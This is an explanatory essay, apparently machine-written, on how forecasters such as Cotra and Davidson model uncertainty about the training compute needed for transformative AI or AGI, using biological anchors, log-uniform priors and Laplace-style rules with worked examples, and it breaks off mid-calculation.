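# How forecasters represent uncertainty about the compute needed for human-level AI

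## What the probability distribution describes

Compute-based forecasting is a method of estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human-level ability. A forecaster estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to build such a system, projects how many a developer will be able to pay for in each future year, and finds the date when the affordable number exceeds the required number. The required number is uncertain by many factors of ten, so forecasters represent it with a probability distribution. Most later work either follows or disputes the version of the method in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how urgently to prepare for advanced AI.

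Most of the arithmetic goes into training. The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. The network guesses the answer to an example, and the training procedure compares the guess with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network does better on similar examples. A larger network needs more arithmetic for each example, and a harder task takes more arithmetic to attempt, so the total rises steeply for more ambitious systems.

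The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²¹ FLOP in a million seconds (about twelve days). Training runs differ so much in compute that forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOM), each a factor of ten. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP by Cotra's estimate, more than any other training run of 2019. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, three OOM more than AlphaStar, by 2026.

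AI depends on data and algorithms as well as compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gave several reasons for focusing on compute in its 2022 guide to Cotra's report. Many of the techniques behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on far more hardware. Performance also improves fairly regularly as training runs grow. And compute has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack.

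Forecasters usually try to predict transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world would rival the industrial revolution. Speaking to Daniel Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra quantified this as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Other forecasters try to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. The two concepts overlap, but Cotra thinks a system could transform the economy even if it were somewhat less capable than a human overall, with gaps in its abilities.

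Defining a system by its effects does not specify its internal design, and forecasters cannot estimate the compute needed to train it without that specification. Cotra therefore uses a narrower concept, the "transformative model", which is a single trained network, many copies of which would together bring about the transition.

### Required compute

Cotra's central quantity is the smallest amount of training computation needed to produce a transformative model with the network layouts (architectures) and algorithms of 2020. Her definition assumes that researchers have roughly two to five years to turn these into a working training run, and that they have the data and training environments they need.

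Each part of the definition affects the number. If it omitted the word "smallest", any extremely large training run would qualify. Without the years of engineering, the requirement would cover only designs that already existed in 2020. With twenty years instead of five, researchers would invent new algorithms and the reference year would lose its meaning. The year also sets the standard of success. Cotra explained to Filan that the model must be one that would transform the economy if it were introduced into the world of that year.

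The distribution describes a counterfactual quantity that nobody can observe directly. No developer in 2020 could have paid for the larger training runs. Karnofsky estimated that training a network ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. By the time anybody can afford such a run, the algorithms of 2020 will be obsolete, and nobody will spend the money to learn what they could have done. If a company one day trains a transformative model with 10²⁸ FLOP, observers will learn that 10²⁸ was enough with the algorithms of that day, but not whether 10²⁷ would have been enough or how much more a developer using 2020 methods would have needed. Runs that fall short also provide evidence, but it is ambiguous because a run can fail due to poor data or engineering.

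A sceptic may go further and deny that the number exists, because the amount of arithmetic a task takes depends on the method. Sorting a million names takes on the order of 10¹² comparisons with a crude method and about 2 × 10⁷ with a good one, so "the compute needed to sort a million names" has no value until somebody specifies the procedure. The same seems true of "the compute needed for human-level AI", since nobody knows what the eventual procedure will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made an objection of this kind in his critique of Cotra's report.

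Once a forecaster specifies a reference year for the algorithms, such as 2020, there is an answer to how much compute human-level AI would need, even if nobody knows it. That answer may be infinite, because 2020 methods might stop improving below human level however large the training run, so the forecaster has to reserve some probability for the case where no amount of compute is enough.

Even a well-defined quantity may be the wrong one to care about, because the first transformative system may come from methods that bear little resemblance to those of 2020. Epoch AI's guide therefore treats the answer to Cotra's question as a soft upper bound. Training one enormous network is an unusually brute-force route, so if another route needs less compute, somebody may take it first, and TAI would then arrive earlier than the calculation suggests. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that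 the brute-force route would work at some scale, so the estimate provides no bound for someone who thinks it never would.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines algorithmic progress as improvements in algorithms and architectures that reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. To account for this progress in later years, forecasters use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP in 2020 terms.

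Medians from different forecasts are comparable only after they are converted to the algorithms of the same year. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, for example, its author gives a personal distribution for TAI centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. The historical rate of algorithmic progress cited in the interactive model, from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on computer vision, is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, three years of progress reduce the compute needed by 1.2 orders of magnitude, so 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms is equivalent to a little over 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

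The sceptic's point about algorithms also applies to this step. Erdil and Besiroglu's 80% interval for the rate of algorithmic progress runs from 0.244 to 0.775, but it is for image-processing programs. Epoch AI adds a separate multiplier because progress towards transformative models may be faster or slower. The conversion also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same factor in a run of 10³³ FLOP as in the far smaller runs where researchers measured the saving, an assumption nobody has been able to check.

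### Degrees of belief

The probabilities in these forecasts are degrees of belief rather than frequencies. For a fixed set of algorithms, the required compute is a single number, so there are no repeated trials in which to count how often 10³⁰ FLOP was enough. Davidson calls his probabilities "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", and Cotra likewise labels her distributions subjective. A forecaster who gives a 30% probability that 10³⁰ FLOP would suffice considers odds of seven to three against it fair on present evidence.

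The width of a distribution measures the forecaster's ignorance. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of required compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and that people should have been very uncertain about when TAI would arrive both before and after reading her report. She objected to the way people talking about the question split into two camps. One held that computers already matched the brain and AGI could come any day, while the other held that current methods would never get there, which put AGI about seventy years away. She thought so little was known that most people should spread their belief across the dates in between.

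Careful people can disagree about probabilities that express degrees of belief. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8%, but other inputs he finds plausible give between 1% and 18%. He expects that different people using his framework would reach different results. No single outcome could prove one of these figures wrong, but a critic can still ask whether the forecaster has left out evidence or counted it twice, and whether the distribution has consequences the forecaster would reject.

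Forecasters also use judgement to choose the shape of the distribution. In later work, Davidson starts with a log-uniform distribution, which gives the same probability to every order of magnitude between two endpoints, while Cotra uses a weighted combination of six hypotheses. Both use biology to estimate where on the scale the distribution should begin and end.

### The biological reference quantities

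The human brain is the one known system with human-level general intelligence, and forecasters can try to express what it does in FLOP. Cotra takes a central figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from a report by Joe Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. The basic argument, as she explained it to Filan, starts from the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them. Each fires about once a second, and each firing does work comparable to between one and ten FLOP. There are about a thousand times fewer nerve cells than synapses, so the computation inside a nerve cell matters to the total only if it is more than a thousand times the computation at a synapse. Critics reply that the brain is poorly understood and may do much more computation than this count includes. Carlsmith found most of the candidates for this extra computation not very plausible,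 but the figure remains uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude.

This is the speed needed to run the program, not to find it. Earlier forecasters, including Ray Kurzweil, compared it directly with the price of hardware and expected AGI when a machine as fast as a brain became cheap. By Cotra's account, this tended to put the date between 2010 and 2030. She thinks they left out the larger cost, which is training. A computer that could run the brain's program is no use until training has found that program.

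Biology offers two very different measures of that search. The smaller is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, from infancy to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. The estimate is proportional to the brain figure, so if the brain actually performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the estimate rises to 10²⁶ FLOP.

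The larger measure counts the evolution of the brain as part of the search. Nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which is about 10¹⁶ seconds. For the computation going on at any one moment, Cotra uses nematodes, tiny worms that she takes as typical of our ancestors over the whole period. She assumes a population of 10²¹ animals, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Then:

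10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

On this reckoning the whole of AlphaStar's training equals less than a second of evolution.

Cotra says she spent less time thinking about the hypothesis that rests on this evolution figure than about any of her other five. The figure may be too high as a guide to what engineers would need, because evolution was under no pressure to keep populations small, and survival and reproduction were a very noisy signal of success. It may also be too low. Cotra mentions that simulating the DNA of simple early animals could take more computation than simulating their few nerve cells, and *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* argues that the bound may be vastly understated.

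The two biological training figures differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. They give forecasters reference points on a scale that would otherwise have none, but each needs correcting before it can serve as an estimate of required compute. A network built with 2020 methods might learn much less efficiently than a child, or search much more efficiently than natural selection, and forecasters must again use judgement to decide how large either correction should be.

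### From compute to dates

The remaining step is a comparison. Let R stand for required compute with the algorithms of the reference year. Let A(Y) be the largest physical training run that somebody could pay for in year Y, and let g(Y) be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has grown by then. A transformative model is affordable in year Y if R divided by g(Y) is no more than A(Y), so

P(TAI by year Y) = P(R ≤ g(Y) × A(Y)).

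The product on the right is effective compute. If the forecaster is also unsure of g and A, the probability is an average over their possible values.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the largest affordable run today is 10²⁶ FLOP. Over the next ten years, budgets grow tenfold and a dollar comes to buy ten times as much computation, so the largest run reaches 10²⁸ physical FLOP. Algorithms become a hundred times as efficient over the same period, making that run equivalent to 10³⁰ effective FLOP. At a steady pace, effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude a decade, or two every five years.

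Two forecasters might both put the median of required compute at 10³² FLOP. The first is very unsure and assigns 10% probability to each order of magnitude from 10²⁷ to 10³⁷. The second is more confident and uses a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with 5% below 10³⁰ and 5% above 10³⁴.

| Years from now | Effective compute affordable | P(TAI by then), wide distribution | P(TAI by then), narrow distribution |
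|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10% | under 1% |
| 10 | 10³⁰ FLOP | 30% | 5% |
| 15 | 10³² FLOP | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 10³⁴ FLOP | 70% | 95% |

The forecasters agree on the median date, but their probabilities for the next ten years differ by a factor of six. In this example, the difference comes only from the width and shape of their distributions. If effective compute grew half as fast, every entry in the first column would double, even if neither forecaster changed their opinion about AI.

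The invented pace is close to the one in Cotra's report. According to Epoch AI's guide, she assumes that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, and spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025. Over a decade these come to about 1.2, 1.0 to 1.5, and 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly four in all. She also caps the growth, limiting spending, for instance, to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Even without the caps, crossing 22 orders of magnitude at four a decade would take 55 years, so uncertainty about the compute needed leads to uncertainty about the date. Cotra told Filan she was uncertain between about 10 years and 80.

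Forecast dates are just as sensitive to the assumed rate of growth. Replacing Cotra's assumption about algorithms with the computer-vision rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year raises total growth to nearly seven orders of magnitude a decade, enough to cover the same 22 orders of magnitude in a little over thirty years. A forecaster can therefore be right about the required compute and still get the date wrong by decades. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective essay on Cotra's report, calls its premises impressively correct but judges that a date centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

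The formula also equates the year somebody could pay for the training run with the year TAI arrives. Cotra acknowledges that this is a proxy. TAI could arrive earlier if several specialised systems jointly transformed the economy before any single model could, or later if suitable data or training environments were scarce. She judged this uncertainty considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty about required compute.

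She told Filan that she trusted the median most, and that giving all six hypotheses equal weight barely moved it but substantially changed the probabilities for the first five and ten years. Open Philanthropy's decisions depended mainly on those early years.

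## Tom Davidson's prior, which spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude

In his 2021 report, Tom Davidson used a log-uniform distribution for the compute needed to build AGI, as one of four ways of modelling compute. This distribution gives the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP as much probability as the step from 10³⁵ to 10³⁶. Most of the report develops another distribution, which treats each small increase in effort as a new attempt at AGI and gives later attempts less probability than earlier ones.

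### The log-uniform distribution and its endpoints

Suppose that required compute C lies somewhere between a and b. The log-uniform density is

f(c) = 1 / (c × ln(b/a)),

and the probability that a run of c FLOP would be enough is

P(C ≤ c) = log(c/a) / log(b/a).

The second formula is the number of orders of magnitude from a to c, divided by the number from a to b. If the range runs from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, each of the 20 orders of magnitude gets 5% of the probability. The probability that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough is 9/20, or 45%, and the median is 10³¹. A uniform distribution over the number of FLOP itself would be much stranger, because it would put 90% of the probability between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁴¹.

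The standard argument for the log-uniform shape comes from Harold Jeffreys and, later, E. T. Jaynes, who both worked on how to express ignorance as a probability. Someone with no idea of a quantity's scale, they argued, should hold the same distribution whatever unit they measure it in. Let f be the density for compute in FLOP, and let a second person count in units of k FLOP. A value of u in the new unit is ku in the old one, so converting f gives the second person the density k × f(ku). Ignorance of scale requires this to be the same function as f, for every k:

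k × f(ku) = f(u).

Setting u = 1 gives f(k) = f(1)/k, so the density must be proportional to 1/c. The integral of 1/c from any number to ten times that number is ln 10, so every order of magnitude gets the same probability.

The difficulty is that 1/c has no finite total over all positive numbers. There are infinitely many orders of magnitude, and if each has the same probability, however small, the sum is infinite. A forecaster therefore has to choose endpoints, and someone who can say that the answer lies between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP does know something about its scale. Ignorance settles only how to fill the range. The endpoints determine how much probability each order of magnitude gets, as a change in the upper one shows:

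| | Upper endpoint 10⁴¹ | Upper endpoint 10⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude in the range | 20 | 29 |
| Probability of each | 5% | 3.4% |
| Probability that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough | 45% | 31% |
| Median | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP |

At the pace in Cotra's report, about four orders of magnitude a decade, raising the endpoint from 10⁴¹ to 10⁵⁰ makes the median date eleven years later. The higher endpoint is hard to dismiss, because 10⁴¹ comes from Cotra's rough estimate of the computation in evolution, and some critics think that estimate is far too low.

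The choice of which quantity to spread probability over can matter even more. In an invented example, the largest run today uses 10²⁵ effective FLOP and the range ends at 10⁴¹. Effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude a decade for 20 years, then by one a decade for another 80 once budgets stop rising. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude gives the first 20 years 50%. Another who spreads it evenly over the dates in the same century gives those years 20%, and her median is 30 years later. Both could say their distribution expresses ignorance. They would agree only if effective compute grew by the same number of orders of magnitude every year.

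A forecaster who argues from ignorance of scale and uses the same endpoints also gets the same distribution for quantities they know to be different. For example, the compute needed with the algorithms of 2050 is probably much smaller than the compute needed with those of 2020, and it cannot be larger, because the old methods will still be available.

### Laplace's rule and its first trial

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field. Since then, this person has learned only how much time, research and compute went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. He deliberately leaves out everything AI systems have achieved, so the answer is a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence.

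One way to answer it is Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it rose on each of the past N days. He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that before any observations, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the N observed sunrises.

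For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial. After 64 failed trials from 1956 to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of success within the 16 years to 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. By that rule, the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years, though the person in isolation would know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. This early optimism carries over into the forecast for 2036, because only the record of failure lowers the probability under Laplace's rule. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The probability for the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

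### Four inputs

Davidson therefore generalises the rule. A forecaster has to choose:

- a trial definition, such as a calendar year or a 1% increase in compute;
- a regime start-time, the point from which failures count as evidence;
- a first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds;
- a number of virtual successes, meaning imaginary successes like the one in Laplace's rule. The fewer there are, the faster the forecaster loses confidence as trials fail.

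If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v).

With one virtual success, the chances for successive trials combine into a short formula. After n failures, the probability of success within the next s trials is

s / (m + n + s), where m = N − 1.

The number m is also the forecaster's initial median estimate of how many trials AGI would take. Laplace's rule sets m = 1, which gives 16/(1 + 64 + 16), the 20% above.

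The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some way. The one he finds most informative consists of ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successful cases, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures this list leaves out, he conservatively gives AGI a 25% chance within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50.

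Most of the other classes put upper limits on the estimate. Transformative technologies have been so rare that Davidson thinks the estimate should be below 1/130. Scientific fields were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade, so the estimate should also be below about 1/100. Notable mathematical conjectures, which he considers the least relevant comparison, each have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any year.

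He calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. With calendar-year trials, the central value gives a 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4%, probability of AGI by 2036. The ends of the range give 1.5% and 9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. Using that value would raise the probability for 2036 to about 15%.

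Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by asking how much repeated failure should lower a reasonable person's estimate of the chance of success. Suppose someone starts with an annual chance of 1/100 and then sees 50 years of failure. With 0.1 virtual successes, the chance drops to 1/600, which he thinks is an overreaction because 50 failures were quite likely. With ten virtual successes, even 100 failures lower it only to 1/110, which seems too small a change. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Within that range, the central forecast only varies from 3.6% to 4.2%.

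The start-time also matters little when trials are calendar years, provided the first-trial probability is low. If each year counts in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and counting them as failures lowers the central forecast only to about 3%. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would lower it to 0.2%, but would give a year of ancient history the same weight as a year of modern research.

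### The beta-geometric distribution

Behind these formulas is a probability distribution over p, the unknown chance of success in each trial. Davidson uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the numbers of virtual successes and virtual failures. Each real failure adds one to the failures and shifts the curve towards lower values of p. Averaging over p produces a beta-geometric distribution for the trial on which AGI first arrives. With one virtual success and m virtual failures, the probability that this is trial n is

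P(n) = m / [(m + n − 1)(m + n)].

The probability that AGI arrives on a given trial is highest for the first trial. It falls after that because a later trial takes place only if all the earlier ones fail, and because a long run of failures is evidence that p is small. But it falls slowly. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, there is a 33% chance that AGI takes more than 600 years of effort and an 11% chance that it takes more than 2,500.

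The beta-geometric distribution suits a forecaster who has no idea how much compute AGI needs, but it works poorly for one who does. In an appendix to his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson considers somebody who is sure that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% confident that 10⁴⁰ would be enough. If each order of magnitude is a trial, the distribution puts more than half the probability below 10²³. Raising the confidence to 95% puts more than half below 10²¹. The distribution's tail is so long that it can leave little probability beyond 10⁴⁰ only by putting most of it near 10²⁰. Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution in such cases.

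### Trials measured in research and compute

Calendar years don't reflect the amount of research effort, so Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He chooses the first-trial probability so that this definition would give the same forecast as calendar years if the field had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. Counts of published papers suggest that AI grew by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contains roughly two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. The extra past trials count as failures and lower the probability of AGI by 2036, but the extra future trials raise it by more, so it goes from 4% to 8%.

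With compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. An order of magnitude contains about 231 such trials. The reasoning comes from a simple model of research, in which the level of AI technology A rises with the largest amount of compute C:

dA/dt = δ × (dC/dt) × A^φ.

Here δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress makes further progress easier. If φ is below 1, as studies of other research fields suggest, the solution is a power law, so every 1% increase in C raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This assumption puts the forecast on a logarithmic scale. He also considers giving equal absolute increases in A equal chances, but that would concentrate the probability in far fewer orders of magnitude than he thinks his uncertainty warrants.

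Davidson starts counting trials from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3, a language model that took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Lower prices and higher spending had together increased compute by nearly 18 orders of magnitude without producing AGI. For 2036, Davidson assumes that compute will be 100 times cheaper than in 2020, and he considers budgets of $100 million and $100 billion for the largest run. Compute would then grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude after 2020 with the smaller budget, or 6.3 with the larger.

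The smaller budget now looks much too low. Epoch AI's projection of ten notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 implies growth of at least 2.5 orders of magnitude in six years, slightly faster than steady growth to Davidson's $100 billion training run would require.

Davidson still needs a first-trial probability for compute, and one way to get it is from the researcher-year figure. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that period, so Davidson treats five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research. This gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of 7% for the smaller budget and 13% for the larger.

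### Biological reference points

His other method uses Carlsmith's brain figure, Cotra's lifetime and evolution totals, and a quantity he calls brain debugging compute. Developers would have to run the first AGI for at least two weeks, or about 10⁶ seconds, to find its faults. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the minimum is 10¹⁵ × 10⁶ = 10²¹ FLOP. He does not literally believe any of these hypotheses but thinks they are useful guides, and he builds three models from them.

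The evolutionary anchor gives AGI no chance below 10²¹ FLOP and a 50% chance by 10⁴¹. Its start-time is when training runs reached 10²¹ FLOP, so earlier failures to build AGI don't affect the estimate. The lifetime anchor gives a 50% chance by 10²⁴ FLOP and keeps the start-time of 1956. The log-uniform model spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP and leaves 20% for higher amounts.

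| Compute model | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from researcher-years | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
| Average of the four | 11% | 20% |

The evolutionary anchor gives AGI by 2036 a better chance than the lifetime anchor does, even though its median is 17 orders of magnitude higher. The formula for one virtual success shows why, with m, n and s measured in orders of magnitude. In the evolutionary anchor, the median lies 20 orders of magnitude above the start, and only 2.5 had been tried without success by 2020, so the smaller budget gives 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. In the lifetime anchor, the median lies about 18 above the start, but nearly 18 had already been tried without success. Most of the difference arises because the evolutionary anchor ignores failures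 below 10²¹ FLOP.

The log-uniform prior assigns 4% to each order of magnitude. Training runs up to 2020 had already covered about 10% of the total probability, leaving 90%. The smaller budget covers another 3.3 orders of magnitude, so its probability is 3.3 × 4% divided by 90%, or about 15%. Moving the upper endpoint from 10⁴¹ to 10⁵⁰, while keeping 20% above it, lowers the results for the two budgets to about 10% and 19%.

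Davidson bases this growth only on cheaper hardware and larger budgets, not on better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improved by two orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2036, roughly the pace in Cotra's report, the log-uniform probability for the smaller budget would rise from 15% to 24%.

The log-uniform and evolutionary models produce fairly similar numbers for 2036, but they treat failure in opposite ways. The difference shows up in the hazard per order of magnitude, the probability that the next tenfold increase in compute suffices, given that nothing so far has:

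| Orders of magnitude tried above 10²¹ without success | Log-uniform, 20% above 10⁴¹ | Evolutionary anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 5% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 10% | 2.8% |
| 19 | 17% | 2.5% |

Under the log-uniform distribution, each order of magnitude that fails to produce AGI leaves fewer remaining, so the next one is more likely to produce it. In the evolutionary anchor, the same failures suggest that AGI is hard, so the next order of magnitude becomes less likely to produce it. The right response depends on how much the forecaster trusts evolution as an upper limit. Someone who strongly believes that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough should become more hopeful as compute approaches that amount.

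### The combined estimate

Averaging the four compute models and the two budgets gives 15% for AGI by 2036, with a preferred range of 2% to 25%. That is nearly four times the 4% from measuring effort in calendar years and about twice the 8% from measuring it in researcher-years. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of how to measure effort, which also separated the forecaster who was uniform over compute from the one who was uniform over dates.

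Davidson combines the results with a hyperprior, a prior over the rules themselves. In his central case, calendar years, researcher-years and compute each start with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights for the absence of AGI by 2020. Suppose two rules start with equal weight, and AGI had an 80% chance of arriving by 2020 under one and a 1% chance under the other. Its absence was about five times as likely under the second rule, so that rule's weight rises from 50% to 83%.

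He first thought this step was optional, but found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. For example, suppose a button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, with even odds between the two. A person who never changes those odds gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of hearing one within three presses. But they also believe there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound. Someone could exploit this inconsistency by offering them a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

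The adjustment most reduces the weight of rules that made early AGI likely. When Davidson pairs his most aggressive compute rule with the calendar-year rule, the compute rule's weight drops from 50% to 23%, and the combined probability of AGI by 2036 drops from 13% to 8%. When he pairs the evolutionary anchor with the calendar-year rule, the anchor's weight rises to 55%, because its late start excludes most of the past failures to develop AGI. The hyperprior therefore corrects for excessive optimism about the past, but does little to correct for a late start time chosen to justify a high probability.

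Davidson's central estimate is an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. His estimate for 2100 is 20%, with a low of 5% and a high of 35%, so most of the probability is on AGI arriving after this century or never. If AGI does not arrive by 2025, the estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%. Advances in AI between 2020 and 2025 cannot offset this fall, because the method uses only inputs and the absence of AGI. Davidson regards this as a limitation and expects users to add such evidence themselves.

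### Whether the inputs or the shape decide the answer

Davidson concludes that his result depends mainly on his choice of inputs and that another family of distributions would not have changed it much. He has good evidence for this when the trials are calendar years. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast by six, while changing the structure of the model has less effect. In one test, he assumed that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own prior, and kept the chance of completing them all within 100 years at 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

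This test is also part of Davidson's answer to a criticism he discusses at length in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two academics who reviewed the report. The criticism is that AI research is not a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success, since each stage builds on earlier ones and success in the first years was practically impossible. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic, but replies that a model with many stages gives similar answers after a few decades if the forecaster does not know how many stages remain, because by then only one might be left. He also argues that the beta-geometric distribution can describe uncertainty even if AI research does not work like a series of trials.

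The reply works for someone as ignorant as the person in isolation, but not for anyone who thinks they can identify what is missing. Davidson calculates that, after 64 years of effort, the chance of completing the remaining work by 2036 would be 20% if one achievement were missing and 0.8% if three independent ones were. Both figures use Laplace's first-trial probability of 50% for each achievement. He leaves out judgements about what is missing because they depend on contested views about the state of AI.

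Reviewers also proposed reference classes other than Davidson's four, and he agrees that the choice is subjective. He sets the first-trial probability by asking how likely success is within 50 or 100 years, so dividing the same period into months would leave the forecast unchanged. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* overlooked this when calling the prior useless, arguing that AI research has no clear-cut first trial to which anyone could give a sensible probability. It is harder to tell whether the history of other technologies supports any particular probability for AGI, and Davidson claims little about that.

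His claim about the shape is less convincing for compute, where biology provides an upper reference point. The evolutionary and log-uniform models look similar partly because they assign different probabilities, 50% and 80% respectively, to success by 10⁴¹ FLOP. If the beta-geometric distribution also had to reach 80% by then, its median would fall to 10²⁶ FLOP. With the smaller budget, it would give a 31% chance of AGI by 2036, about twice the log-uniform model's 15%. With the larger budget, it would give 46%, compared with 29% for the log-uniform model. The two models would then have the same start-time, compute growth and confidence in the evolutionary limit, so the whole gap would come from the shape.

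Davidson's experience with Laplace's rule made him suspicious of priors justified by simplicity or symmetry, and he advises forecasters to base priors on reference classes wherever they can. He supports the log-uniform model by claiming that AGI is unlikely below 10²¹ FLOP and very likely by 10⁴¹, rather than by using the Jeffreys–Jaynes argument, which appeals to symmetry.

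## Ajeya Cotra's neural-network estimates, made by multiplying uncertain factors

Davidson's log-uniform model spreads probability over a range without asking what the compute would be used for. Cotra's neural-network estimates start from a description of the training run. She assumes that developers scale up the kinds of network that existed in 2020 until one performs roughly as much computation as a human brain, and then works out how much data that network would need. She can only estimate each quantity within a range, so Cotra gives each a probability distribution and multiplies them:

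training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs in one subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are the constants of a scaling law, a formula fitted to existing networks. It puts the number of data points needed at K × P^α.

Epoch AI explains that a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that reads 4,000 words a second processes about a thousand subjective seconds' worth of text every second.

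Cotra tries the formula on a modest goal, a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. Learning a game well takes a person several hours, and she sets the horizon at one hour. With K = 1700 and α = 0.8, the network needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points, so the total is

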